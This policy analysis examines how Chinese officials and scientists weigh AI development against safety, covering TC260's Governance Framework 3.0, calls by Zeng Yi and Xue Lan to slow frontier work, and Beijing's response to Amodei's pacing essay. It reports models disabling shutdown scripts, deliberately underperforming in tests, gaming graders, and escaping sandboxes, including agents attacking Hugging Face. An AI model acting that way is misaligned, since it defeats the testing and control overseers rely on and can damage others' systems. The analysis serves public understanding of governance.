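The English phrase "development gap" comes from TechRadar's *'New arena for strategic rivalry'*, whose summary gives only five risks. Chen's own heading is about monopoly making technological development more unbalanced. He is complaining about foreign restrictions more than warning that China's own regulation could make it fall behind, so his article supports light regulation less strongly than the English phrase suggests.

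State Security Minister Chen Yixin wants China to respond to AI's risks by building faster. Lianhe Zaobao's *中国国安部长陈一新提AI六大风险* reports that he called for more research on AI's basic principles, chips, development frameworks and software, and for shared data and computing infrastructure. He also called for firm Party leadership, a platform for supervising AI security, early warnings and regular safety guidance for companies.

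Chen can ask for both speed and control because he mostly applies them to different things. He wants Chinese technology to develop quickly, and he wants control over hostile foreigners, careless users and the spread of information. None of his six headings is about an AI system escaping its developer's control, and the remedies that Lianhe Zaobao reports would not slow the training of Chinese models. Speed and control conflict most when they apply to the same thing, such as a Chinese frontier model with dangerous abilities.

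Chen's job explains some of this emphasis, since his ministry catches spies and protects the political system. Henry Gao, a law professor at Singapore Management University, concludes from the article that Beijing sees AI safety as a confrontation and not as a shared humanitarian task. That describes Chen's view fairly but generalizes too far about Beijing, because experts working under the cyberspace regulator published a document the next day that contains much more about loss of control.

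### What the Governance Framework says

The document was version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, released in Jinan on 14 September 2026. China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) attributes it to the Chinese government. Xinhua's official notice, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), identifies the issuer more precisely as TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, which drafted the framework with research institutes and companies under the regulator's guidance. A day later, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun cited the framework as evidence of China's efforts and said that Beijing put equal emphasis on development and security, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026).

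The Framework is not binding, but it indicates what companies may have to do in a few years, because officials can later turn parts of it into requirements. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes the previous version as a roadmap for standards.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) gives development and security equal weight, calls innovation the "first priority", and makes preventing risk both the starting point and the final aim of governance. All three statements appear in one sentence, and supporters of speed and supporters of caution can each quote the part that supports their view. The framework favours regulatory sandboxes, but it also calls for prompt action on dangers to national security and human survival, and for research towards agreed norms on "catastrophic risks".

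In the preface, they warn that AI has begun to accelerate its own development, with models that learn, optimise and recursively improve themselves. They write that whether the speed and direction of this progress will exceed what people can foresee and control "needs attention and vigilance". This prospect can persuade one official to hurry, because a small lead might grow as models improve themselves, and another to be careful. The preface does not specify when a developer should stop.

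The drafters say they are seeking the right answers to four "questions of the times" about AI. These appear to be the questions Xi raised when he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. People's Daily quotes him asking how people should get along with machines that begin to think, how to ensure security when algorithms take part in decisions, and how governance can keep up when technology challenges ethics.

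### Loss of control in the three versions

TC260 released the original Framework on 9 September 2024 to encourage governments, companies and researchers to agree on AI safety, according to *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), an English edition by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards. The Framework treated loss of control as a distant possibility. CNA reports that it said nobody could rule out a future AI that acquired resources by itself, copied itself, became self-aware and competed with people for control.

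A year later, version 2.0 added that a sudden leap in intelligence might come before such a bid for power. It also made preventing loss of control one of its governing principles. SESEC notes that this version had more detailed categories of risk and introduced principles for grading them. Sheehan and Singer also saw in it a growing concern about the abuse of open-source models.

Version 3.0 cites industry reports of things that models had already done. Some reportedly kept working after a user told them to shut down, by altering or disabling the shutdown script. Others recognised that they were in a test and deliberately did worse or concealed their actions. Still others exploited flaws in a test environment to raise their scores, broke out of it and entered real systems.

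The Framework identifies neither the models nor the reports, so readers cannot check each example from the text alone. The last example resembles the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face by escaped OpenAI agents, which CNA mentions. The drafters also point out that such behaviour makes safety tests less reliable. This is a serious problem for any government that relies on testing models before release, as China's does.

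### Open models, agents and grades of risk

The drafters favor neither open nor closed models. They say that the maker of a closed model designs its safeguards alone, so outsiders have difficulty auditing them and users cannot adapt them. They add that anyone can weaken or remove the safeguards of an open model, and that its maker cannot repair every copy in use. The drafters are franker about the drawbacks of open release than most official promotion of open source is, but they do not conclude that any model is too dangerous to release.

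The drafters list export controls alongside technical faults among AI's inherent safety risks, saying that some countries cut off supplies of chips, software and services to create barriers to development. Like Chen, they can then present the development of Chinese chips as a safety measure. Domestic chips would protect a company from losing its supply, but they would not make its model less likely to deceive a tester.

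The Framework's discussion of the risks of using AI now has separate sections on agents and robots. An agent may have more permissions than it needs, misunderstand its goal, use a tool that an attacker has tampered with, or store false information in its memory. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을* compares the Framework's appendix on agents to managing employees. Each agent should have its own identity and only the permissions its work requires, and a person should approve risky actions. When a company retires an agent, it should cancel the agent's credentials and stop any processes still running.

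TC260 would grade a system's risks by its field of use, level of intelligence and scale of use, and match the safeguards to the grade. OhmyNews reports five levels, with more detailed rules for each industry to come. These criteria suit a hospital chatbot better than a model still in the laboratory, which has few users and no settled purpose. Chinese officials are willing to single out frontier models by numerical thresholds, as in the October 2026 draft export rules, at least when they want to control who may receive the technology.

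### From guidance to a compulsory standard for agents

Officials have moved closer to binding rules for agents. In the May 2026 guidelines, the cyberspace regulator, economic planner and industry ministry named "operational loss of control" as a security risk. They said users should know what decisions an agent makes by itself and should keep the final say, according to CNA. They also promoted agents in the same document, so they clearly do not want companies to wait until every problem is solved.

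In late July the Standardization Administration ordered the drafting of a compulsory national standard called "Basic requirements for the security of agent applications", according to a weekly bulletin from a state engineering centre for industrial cybersecurity. Brian Tse, head of Concordia AI, told CNA that it would be the first such standard in the world. The order does not yet place any duty on companies. Judging by its title, the standard will cover applications, so a developer might not have to meet it while training a frontier model.

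The regulator's officials have so far only given warnings about frontier models. Wang Lihong warned about sandbox escapes on 1 September, and the Framework mentioned them two weeks later. This suggests that the concern was institutional and not just Wang's own, but neither the remarks nor the Framework obliges developers to do anything.

### Which dangers have binding rules

China's rules are strictest about the content AI systems produce for the public and their effects on users. Regulators can use the filing requirement to keep a chatbot off the market, but the most serious warnings about frontier models are still in documents without legal force.

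| Danger | Main instrument | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal or politically sensitive chatbot answers | Generative AI measures and filing | Binding; the regulator can block a launch |
| Emotional dependence on AI companions | Measures on humanlike services | Binding since 15 July 2026 |
| Agents that exceed their permissions | Guidelines of May 2026 | Guidance; compulsory standard in preparation |
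| Models that deceive testers or escape a sandbox | Framework 3.0 | Guidance |
| AI that accelerates its own development | Framework 3.0 | Warning in the preface |

In one week of July 2026, the binding measures on AI companions took effect, while the industry adopted only a voluntary pact on how agents should handle personal information, according to the same bulletin. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told The New York Times that Chinese rules concentrate on information control and data protection. By contrast, California's new AI law requires companies to plan for a system that exceeds human control or causes a large number of deaths, according to the newspaper.

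Political priorities explain part of this pattern, since the Party's leaders already guard closely against criticism of the kind a chatbot might produce. Political content is also easier to test for. Officials can ask a chatbot a list of forbidden questions and count the bad answers, but they have no equally simple test for whether a model is hiding an ability. A defender of the government could add that Chinese regulators often issue guidance before binding rules, as they are now doing for agents.

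Jiang Tianjiao, an associate professor at Fudan University, told The New York Times that China does not want strict rules, "especially hard law", to reduce companies' incentive to innovate. His explanation fits the lack of binding rules for frontier models but not the strict rules on content, which the government imposes despite the burden on companies. Officials accept somewhat slower development when they consider a danger important enough, so their preference for guidance on frontier risks reflects their priorities.

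### How the formula works in hard cases

The 2023 rules on generative AI show officials choosing between the two goals. In the draft, regulators required all training data to comply with China's information controls. According to The New York Times, this would have set developers back by months, because their models learned partly from foreign websites with material that China censors. In the final version, regulators gave developers more freedom in training and applied the controls to a model's output only when the public could use the model. CNA reports that companies still held back their chatbots for months until the rules were ready.

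Regulators also put control first with assisted driving. Carmakers had expected approval for more advanced systems in 2025 and were preparing for mass production. In March that year, three university students died in a crash involving a Xiaomi car in its assisted-driving mode, and regulators slowed the approvals. The harm was visible, and the government already had the power to withhold permission. Neither is true of a frontier model that has misbehaved only in a laboratory.

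Officials were less decisive about OpenClaw, one of the open-source "lobster" agents Chen later criticised. In March 2026 the industry ministry's platform for cyber threats issued a list of six things to do and six to avoid when using it. The platform warned that attackers could enter a company's network or take over a user's financial account. A national emergency centre said OpenClaw's default settings were so weak that an intruder could easily gain complete control. The bulletin's March issue reports that, in the same week, many local governments published policies to support the use of OpenClaw and the one-person companies that people were building with it.

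Central bodies handled security and local governments handled development, so both could say they were following the formula. But nobody had decided whether local governments should wait for the software to become safer before subsidising it. Users received both encouragement and warnings, and had to judge the risk themselves. That may be acceptable when most of the damage falls on the person who installs the agent, but less so when an attacker can use the agent to enter an employer's network.

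Kimi K3 is a harder case still for this position, because officials can't keep adjusting the rules for a model that anyone can download, as they can for a service that a company runs on its own computers. The Chinese company Moonshot released the model, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, as open source in late July 2026. On 31 July, NDRC spokesman Jiang Yi praised Moonshot and DeepSeek for open models on this scale and promised a "dynamic balance" between development and security. In August, K3 got past a sandbox at the UK AI Security Institute, according to researchers cited by CNA.

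## The case for slower development of the most advanced systems

A small group of Chinese scientists and policy advisers doubts that governments can keep adjusting their rules while companies build ever more capable AI, because a system that far surpassed people might do irreversible harm before anyone could correct a mistake. Some of them would therefore accept pacing, or deliberately slowing the development of frontier models so that safety work can keep up. The two best known are Zeng Yi and Xue Lan, who both advise the government but have no power to regulate companies.

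### Zeng Yi: better slow than sorry

Zeng is a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, directs a Beijing city institute for AI safety, and sits on a national committee on AI governance. In March 2023 he signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, which asked laboratories to pause development of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.

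He explained why he had signed in an interview that May with the Shanghai newspaper Wen Hui Bao. He told Shen (2023) that companies were rushing into large models but few talked about preventing the risks, and that a potential danger could become a real one within weeks. He considered a six-month pause necessary but doubted that it would be long enough to think the risks through and guard against them.

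At the time, he was more worried about existing AI than about superintelligence. In *Avoiding Catastrophic Risks for Healthy Development of AI*, a June 2023 article for Global Times, he argued that current systems do not understand what people are or what death is, so they could threaten lives without "realizing" it, and people might not notice in time.

By February 2026 his main concern had become superintelligence. He told a People's Daily commentator that developers could handle problems such as privacy leaks and disinformation by repeatedly attacking, defending and evaluating their models. In the English excerpts printed in China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), he describes artificial general intelligence as a tool with many possible uses that approaches or reaches human intelligence. He says superintelligence would surpass people in every respect and develop its own consciousness,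 so people might not understand much of what it thought or did.

Zeng argues that even a small mismatch between such a system's goals and human values could lead to catastrophe, because the system would be so capable. Today's main method of teaching a model values is to have people rate its answers, then train it to favour the kind they prefer. Zeng expects this method to fail. He doesn't explain why, but one likely reason is that people cannot reliably rate work they don't understand. He wants safety to be the first priority, and he says developers should not lower a model's guardrails to avoid losing some of its abilities.

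It is less clear what Zeng would halt. China Daily's introduction to the interview mentions an open letter that called for a temporary "prohibition" on superintelligence. This was almost certainly the October 2025 statement. Its signatories wanted a ban until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that superintelligence could be developed safely, according to The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*. In the published excerpts, Zeng does not ask for a ban himself. He says countries with advanced AI should prevent the "reckless development of superintelligence in the absence of rules", and that it is "better to slow down a bit". He would let companies keep using and improving AI as a tool.

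This restriction is much narrower than a halt to AI, but Zeng gives no test for when a system is about to stop being a tool. A model that matched human researchers would still be a tool by his definition, yet it might be able to help build the superintelligence he fears. A government would need a measurable limit, such as the amount of compute used in training or a model's score on tests of dangerous abilities.

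Zeng's remedy is also uncertain. He hopes superintelligence will develop moral intuition, empathy and altruism by itself, since rules imposed from outside may not be enough. Nobody knows how to check that a machine has these qualities, and one that acted on its own moral judgment might resist correction. In July 2023 he told the UN Security Council that people had not given superintelligence any practical reason to protect them, and that finding one might take decades. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes this statement. Its publisher, MIRI, is an American non-profit that campaigns for an international halt to the development of superintelligence. If finding a reason does take decades, Zeng's argument would justify a greater slowdown than the "a bit" he asks for.

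### Xue Lan and the pause button

Xue, the Tsinghua dean who rejects the claim that it is too early to regulate AI, has advised the State Council from outside for years. At the end of July 2026, People's Daily published an interview with him, which Pekingnology (2026) translated. He divided AI's risks into misuse, loss of control and disruption to society. He was most concerned about loss of control, and said that both it and misuse had already begun to appear. He said societies once had decades to absorb a new technology, but AI can arrive "like a tsunami" while governments are still carefully writing their rules.

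Xue then said that more and more people in the industry were asking whether it was time to pause. When his interviewer asked whether a pause could work, he did not answer directly. He described a cycle in which AI keeps improving itself without human engineers, so that nobody can know how capable it will become, and called this "a stage that must be avoided".

Xue was thus proposing a line that developers should not cross rather than a general pause. Companies could keep improving their models as long as people remained in charge of the research. But a company could automate its research one task at a time without ever deciding to remove people from it, so there may be no single moment when they stop being in charge. The Governance Framework stated six weeks after Xue's proposal that AI had already begun to accelerate its own development.

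He had apparently gone further in Washington in late April, at a public meeting on Capitol Hill chaired by Senator Bernie Sanders. The Economist's *MAD problem* (2026) reports that he and Zeng called for global efforts to regulate AI and even slow it down. He was more guarded in the People's Daily interview, spending much of it praising China's leadership in AI governance and the benefits of wider AI use.

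### Who wants to slow down, and who wants more safety research

Huang Tiejun, chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, also signed the 2023 letter. He has never withdrawn his support, but by mid-2025 he was recommending stronger safety measures rather than limits on capability. Logogram reports that when asked whether advancing both capability and safety was a contradiction, he replied that one should build a stronger shield instead of blunting the spear. He has also called for investing as much in dealing with risks as in development, though he doubts this is realistic. His academy has produced little safety research.

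Huang claimed in the same interview that the letter was the reason OpenAI had not yet released GPT-5. Logogram finds this implausible because OpenAI had released several other major models in the meantime, including its first reasoning model. So the pause the letter called for, the only one that prominent Chinese scientists publicly endorsed, does not seem to have happened.

Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Laboratory wants safety and capability to improve at the same rate. He calls this the "AI-45° Law", because equal progress would form a 45-degree line on a graph of the two. When safety falls behind, a developer can either do more safety work or hold capability back, and Zhou has chosen to do more safety work. His laboratory does much of China's best work on testing models for dangerous abilities, in Logogram's judgement, but its supposedly safe-by-design model, SafeWork-R1, does not clearly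 differ from models trained in the usual way. Applying his law would also require measuring safety and capability on comparable scales, which nobody knows how to do.

In 2022, before ChatGPT appeared, Zhang Bo of Tsinghua warned that people had already lost control of machines while the machines were still rudimentary. He said people had expected this to happen only when machines approached human intelligence. He recommends rigorous evaluation and supervision from research to use. He would restrict machines that surpassed people, but he has not called for a general slowdown. He also thinks a truly intelligent machine needs some freedom, so control may always reduce capability to some degree.

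Andrew Yao, also at Tsinghua and China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, has given the starkest warnings. He told the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2024 that people had found a way to create a far more powerful new species, and that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". A year later he warned that sufficiently intelligent models would deceive people. He helps to convene the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where Chinese and Western experts issue joint warnings. Yao, Xue and Zhang Yaqin also co-wrote a May 2024 article on extreme AI risks in the journal *Science*, according to Tsinghua University's *我院薛澜教授加入25位专家学者联名在Science杂志发表重磅文章《人工智能飞速进步背景下的极端风险管理》* (2024). In these statements Yao asks for safety work and international coordination but does not propose a pause.

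Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs who now leads a Tsinghua centre on international security, also wants cooperation more than delay. In a February 2025 article, she asked the major AI powers to protect work on catastrophic risks from their political disputes. She also defended open-source models, conceding that they are easier to misuse but arguing that outsiders can find their faults more easily. Releasing models this way would make any later pause harder to enforce, since nobody can recall the copies.

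At least one senior legal scholar has argued that the central government should have the authority to pause development, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. Such a power would fit more easily into Chinese law than a permanent ban, since the cyberspace regulator can already keep a public chatbot offline. But it would have to cover models still in training, which the filing requirement for public chatbots does not.

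### The China AI Safety and Development Association

Members of this group spent much of 2024 trying to create a Chinese counterpart to the AI safety institutes that Britain and the United States had set up the year before. Several organisations in Beijing and Shanghai competed for the role before the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) launched in February 2025, at an event alongside the AI summit in Paris. The Shanghai Qizhi Institute and Xue's institute at Tsinghua hosted the launch.

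*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) gives the fullest account of the association and describes it as a coalition without a single founder. Yao, Xue, Fu Ying and Zeng were the most prominent people behind it, and its members include Tsinghua, the Beijing academy, Shanghai AI Laboratory and research centres under the industry ministry. Fu Ying said it had government support, but it is unclear which ministry supported it or what it may do in the government's name.

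CnAISDA's main job is to represent China in foreign discussions of AI safety, though it also advises the government. Singer and colleagues found that it had no staff, research teams or budget of its own, whereas the British institute had started with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. The British and American institutes also tested frontier models themselves. Some of CnAISDA's members run such tests, but the association itself had no testing programme and could not require Chinese developers to submit models.

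At the launch, the organisers circulated a proposal for early-warning thresholds for AI systems that might pose "catastrophic or existential risks". They also wanted the world to be able to curb the spread and operation of dangerous models. These measures could lead to restrictions on particular systems, but the proposal did not call for a general pause.

The association's name also puts "safety" first in English but "development" first in Chinese. Singer and colleagues suggest that the founders may have wanted to stress safety to foreigners while keeping development first at home. The website seemed to exist only in English.

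### Did Chinese diplomats propose a pause?

The Economist reported on 9 May 2026 that Chinese diplomats "have floated the idea of 'pausing' AI development". A formal proposal from them would carry far more official weight than Zeng's interview, but The Economist does not name the diplomats or say when and where they spoke. 1news.az's *US, China and artificial intelligence* repeats the claim in a summary of the same article, so it is not a second source.

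The quotations MIRI compiled two months later include no official pause proposal, though MIRI had every reason to include one. The closest is a July 2023 speech to the UN Security Council in which Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the UN, called for people to have "the ability to press the stop button at critical moments". Wanting that ability does not imply wanting a pause now. In May 2026 Xie Feng, the ambassador to Washington, similarly said that China and the United States should "check brakes before setting off", according to Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

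Diplomats may well have raised the idea of a pause in private or in passing, as they often do to test reactions. Public evidence does not show that Beijing adopted it, and Chinese state media dismissed an American call for slower development in September.

### Answering the fear of falling behind

Xue and Zeng answer the objection that a slower China would lose to the United States by arguing that the danger is shared. "If one country is not safe, all of us are not safe," Xue said in Washington. If nobody can control superintelligence, the country that builds it first has not won anything. This argument is strong on loss of control but weaker on an ordinary lead in cyberattack or military planning, which a rival could use while keeping its systems under control.

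A shared danger is not necessarily enough reason for a country to slow down alone. Suppose a disaster has a 10% chance if two countries both rush, 7% if only one does and 1% if neither does. A country that slows down alone takes on the whole competitive disadvantage and lowers the risk by only three percentage points, while two countries that slow down together lower it by nine. That is why Zeng wants an international institution as well as national caution, and why he says the first superintelligence might be built without international cooperation but a safe one could not.

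Supporters of caution can also argue that an accident would delay AI development, as Fukushima delayed Chinese nuclear power. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding told The Economist that governments usually act only after a tragedy, citing the Bhopal chemical and Chernobyl nuclear disasters. Zeng goes further, fearing that a mistake with superintelligence could leave no industry, or perhaps no people, to recover.

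The economists' case for adoption also supports slowing China's most advanced work, since it implies that China could do so at little economic cost. Xue told People's Daily that advancing the technology may be only the first half of the process, with large-scale use the second.

Any limits would have to bind both China and the United States. The Economist estimates that the two countries together have 90% of the world's frontier computing power, so an agreement between them would cover nearly everyone able to train such systems. Chinese specialists writing around the May 2026 summit proposed less ambitious steps. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua called a sweeping agreement unrealistic and suggested exchanges on testing methods and ways to communicate about AI incidents. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wanted both countries to share information on accidents and safety tests, but said China would not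 accept being "folded passively" into rules that the United States had written alone. None of these proposals, as Concordia AI reports them, would slow development by itself, but they could build some of the trust that a limit would need.

China would also care a great deal about the form of a limit. A one-year stop by both countries would preserve the United States' lead, while a ceiling on how advanced their systems could be would let the country behind catch up to that level. The 2023 letter was closer to a ceiling, because it covered only systems more powerful than GPT-4, and no Chinese company had one at the time. Zeng's line at superintelligence would work the same way. A ceiling should therefore appeal more to Beijing than a simultaneous stop, and many Americans would dislike it for the same reason.

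Either kind would need verification, perhaps through inspections or reports on data-centre activity. Tong Zhao, an arms-control specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, told The Economist that Chinese strategists generally distrust agreements with a technologically stronger partner. They remember the "unequal treaties" of the nineteenth century and fear a deal that would fix China in second place.

### How much influence they have

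The group's influence shows most clearly in the language about human control. Xue chaired the advisory committee behind the science ministry's 2021 ethical norms, which called for AI to be "always under human control". In the official English version of his July 2026 speech at the World AI Conference, Xi used the same phrase and called for constantly improved measures "to forestall loss of control". Many other officials and researchers use such language, so this does not prove that Xi took it from Xue.

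Other documents show a similar progression. The Carnegie Endowment describes concern about AI safety spreading from elite scientists to policy circles, and the Party leadership called for AI safety oversight in July 2024. The official explanation of that decision covered jobs, privacy and international relations, but not extinction. CnAISDA's organisers proposed their early-warning thresholds two months before Xi called for early warning at the April 2025 study session, but he did not repeat their reference to existential risk.

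The group has also had some effect on companies. Seventeen Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed safety commitments drawn up by an industry alliance guided by the industry ministry. Singer and colleagues see these commitments as a domestic version of the promises companies made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. The commitments are voluntary, and Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as a compliance obligation more than as a research priority, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026).

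Chinese leaders have adopted the group's vocabulary of control much more readily than its willingness to slow down, and the group has mostly lost decisions that would have required China to give something up. When American officials brought technical experts to Geneva for talks in 2024, the Chinese side sent political officials who refused to discuss AI safety until Washington lifted its chip controls, according to people familiar with the meeting. A major state-affiliated think tank later acknowledged the risk of losing control of general AI but ranked it a medium-to-low priority because it considered the danger unlikely in the near term. The government has not given CnAISDA the power to test models, and the planning agency praised Moonshot after the company released Kimi K3.

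Foreigners can easily get a different impression because they hear from this group more than from anyone else in the Chinese debate. Its members speak English, attend summits and sign international letters. Axios' *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China* (2026) presents the Capitol Hill meeting as part of Sanders's effort to replace talk of a race with cooperation, so Xue and Zeng were natural guests. MIRI likewise chose its quotations to show that China wants to coordinate. The quotations are useful evidence that influential Chinese people take extreme risks seriously, but they leave out the officials and company founders who want to go faster.

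Some Americans suspect that the warnings are only for show. Ryan Fedasiuk, a former Biden administration official, told The Economist that China expresses concern about AI safety "to make the Americans look bad". That may explain some diplomatic speeches, but it is a poor explanation for the scientists' warnings. Logogram points out that most of the statements it collected were in Chinese, many from events in China that foreign media did not cover. Zeng gave his reasons for a pause to a Shanghai newspaper. His warning about superintelligence and Xue's remarks on the pause button both came from interviews with People's Daily, the Party's newspaper.

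## Why Beijing rejected the American call to slow down

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay calling for frontier AI to advance more slowly. He feared a loss of control, as Xue Lan and Zeng Yi do, but he also wanted Washington to hold back Chinese AI. Chinese state newspapers attacked the essay the next day. China's foreign ministry said much less, complaining of fearmongering and confrontation but taking no position on whether both countries should slow down.

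### What Amodei asked for

Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that two developments had changed his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because models were helping to build their successors. The second was the July attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents went after targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. The attack did little damage, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

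He had seen little sense in the pause that Zeng and Huang Tiejun endorsed in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about deception or cyberattacks. He now thought researchers could learn a great deal from current models, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He did not want companies to stop training models. He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access, so that they can check its training methods and safety practices as well as its finished models. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately and asked governments to require it of other companies.
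2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support, because such agreements can run into legal obstacles.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible", while taking the difficulty of verification seriously.

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also develops AI, both endorsed the essay.

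Amodei's requests about China went well beyond the third step. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he wanted Washington to deny China powerful AI chips and the machines for making them, and to act against smuggling and Chinese use of data centres abroad. He also wanted better protection against model theft and measures against unauthorised distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one), according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* quotes his prediction that these measures would hold China back enough to "widen America's lead significantly" over the following three to five years.

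### Why he tied slowing down to a lead

Amodei believes that a Chinese lead in AI would put the United States and the world in grave danger, so he would let democracies slow down only as far as they could without losing their lead. On this view, a longer lead gives American companies more time for safety work. If they were nine months ahead and Chinese companies continued at full speed, they could spend six months on safety and still be three months ahead. If chip controls extended the lead to 18 months, they could spend 15 months on safety and still be three months ahead.

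Fist, Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, reason similarly in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. They want to extend the American lead to gain time for managing risks and more leverage in international negotiations, but are less convinced than Amodei that the benefits of pacing outweigh its drawbacks. Anthropic has also argued, in a paper about possible futures in 2028, that democracies must lead in AI and should avoid making it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up.

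The argument is coherent, but its safety plan includes a policy that Beijing regards as hostile. Amodei recognised some of the difficulty, telling CBS News on 13 September that the "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China and other adversaries chose not to slow down, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI*.

### Who replied, and for whom they spoke

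China's commerce ministry used the strongest official language on 9 September, three days before the essay. The FBI and two other American security agencies had accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to distil American models, including Anthropic's Claude. The ministry called the accusation groundless, and said that distillation was normal practice in the industry and that the United States was "pursuing technological hegemony in AI".

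Stan presents those words as the ministry's answer to Amodei. Global Times, which quotes the statement from the ministry's website, says the ministry issued it before the essay, in response to the American government. The ministry was therefore defending Chinese companies against a specific charge, so its statement isn't evidence that Beijing rejected pacing.

Guo Jiakun, the foreign ministry spokesman, responded to the essay when a reporter asked about it on 14 September. He said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance and serve nobody's interest, according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China*. He also called for open and inclusive AI development. This was the government's only reply, and it addressed the tone of the debate more than the proposal.

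Global Times was much harsher. Its 13 September editorial conceded that the essay might look like a statement about safety, but called it "packed with containment provisions targeting China" and in essence a "Cold War playbook". The paper said Amodei wanted to curb Chinese AI through technological barriers, preserve an American monopoly and shut China out of global governance.

China Daily, the state's English-language newspaper for foreign readers, suspected a "coordinated play" by Amodei, Altman and Musk. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* quotes the newspaper's list of the men's supposed aims: to blunt China's advance, win favourable policy at home and keep investors enthusiastic. But the newspaper also wanted China and the United States to cooperate "where neither can manage the consequences alone", and it welcomed their planned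 talks.

Global Times also interviewed several specialists. Xiang Ligang, a commentator on telecoms and technology policy, called Amodei's rhetoric "inappropriate", "groundless" and "hostile". Xiao Qian, the vice-dean of Tsinghua University's institute for international AI governance, thought Amodei was protecting his company's competitive advantage. Liu Shaoshan, who directs robotics research at a Shenzhen institute and once worked with him, said Amodei had mixed up AI safety, national security and business. Global Times could have chosen experts who agreed with its position, so these interviews do not show what most Chinese specialists thought. In May, Xiao herself had proposed exchanges with the United States on testing methods.

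Chen Yixin's article on AI risks is not an answer to Amodei, although it appeared on the same weekend and some foreign reports treated it as part of the response.

### Would the plan lock in an American lead?

Xiang saw a contradiction in asking for China's cooperation while trying to slow China down. Xin Qiang, deputy director of Fudan University's centre for American studies, made a more general point in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), saying that governance should not become a tool to "lock in existing technological advantages". If anything, this criticism was too mild, because Amodei wanted the American lead to grow, not just be preserved.

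But pacing and export controls would affect China in opposite ways. If American companies slowed down and Chinese ones did not, the gap would close, so Beijing had some reason to welcome Amodei's first two steps. President Trump opposed a slowdown for that reason, calling the campaign for one a "SICK conspiracy" and saying it could let China overtake the United States. Chinese newspapers nevertheless attacked the essay as a plan to keep China behind.

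Only the restrictions on chips, distillation and model access would hold China back. Amodei had asked for most of these before he began to campaign for pacing. In July he called for tighter chip controls and a crackdown on "industrial-scale" distillation, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). A Chinese official could reasonably suspect him of using a new safety argument to justify a policy he already wanted. Amodei could reply that faster progress had made it more urgent.

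His case for the restrictions depends partly on a Chinese lead being far more dangerous than an American one. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot stop while China continues, but finds this danger "more asserted than demonstrated". Bauschard asks which capabilities China would lead in, how long the lead would last, and how a small advantage in models would turn into military domination. He also sees a tension in the essay, because if AI becomes powerful enough to outweigh factories, energy and alliances, and may also escape human control, it is not obvious that the United States would control it either.

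Amodei's case also depends on American companies using the extra time for safety. A longer lead would allow them to slow down but would not require it. Congress and the president could tighten the chip controls and ignore the rest of his plan, and American companies could keep racing against a weaker rival. Because Trump was openly hostile to slower development, Beijing had good reason to expect the controls without the slowdown. This objection seems better than Xiang's, since Amodei's plan is not contradictory if Washington carries out all of it.

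Global Times also claimed that shutting China out of AI innovation would increase the risk of losing control of AI. The claim is plausible for safety research and accident reports, because developers who do not share them may repeat one another's mistakes. It is much less plausible for chips, because a company with less computing power will normally take longer to build a dangerous model.

### Does it serve Anthropic's interests?

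Xiao argued that Chinese open-source models were challenging Anthropic on cost, performance and popularity with developers. Liu focused more on investors. He said that once people believe a technology will decide the future of civilisation, they see the company that makes it as "strategic infrastructure". In his view, the company then gains political importance, new competitors find it harder to enter the market, and its valuation rises.

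Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. According to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), it was ahead of OpenAI and had told prospective investors that its potential market exceeded $30 trillion. Karpf, an American critic of the technology industry, supports regulation but doubts that AI companies should police themselves. An agreed slowdown can also benefit the leading company, because rivals have less opportunity to overtake it. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would not mean "sacrificing commercial advantage". A crackdown on distillation would help Anthropic even more directly.

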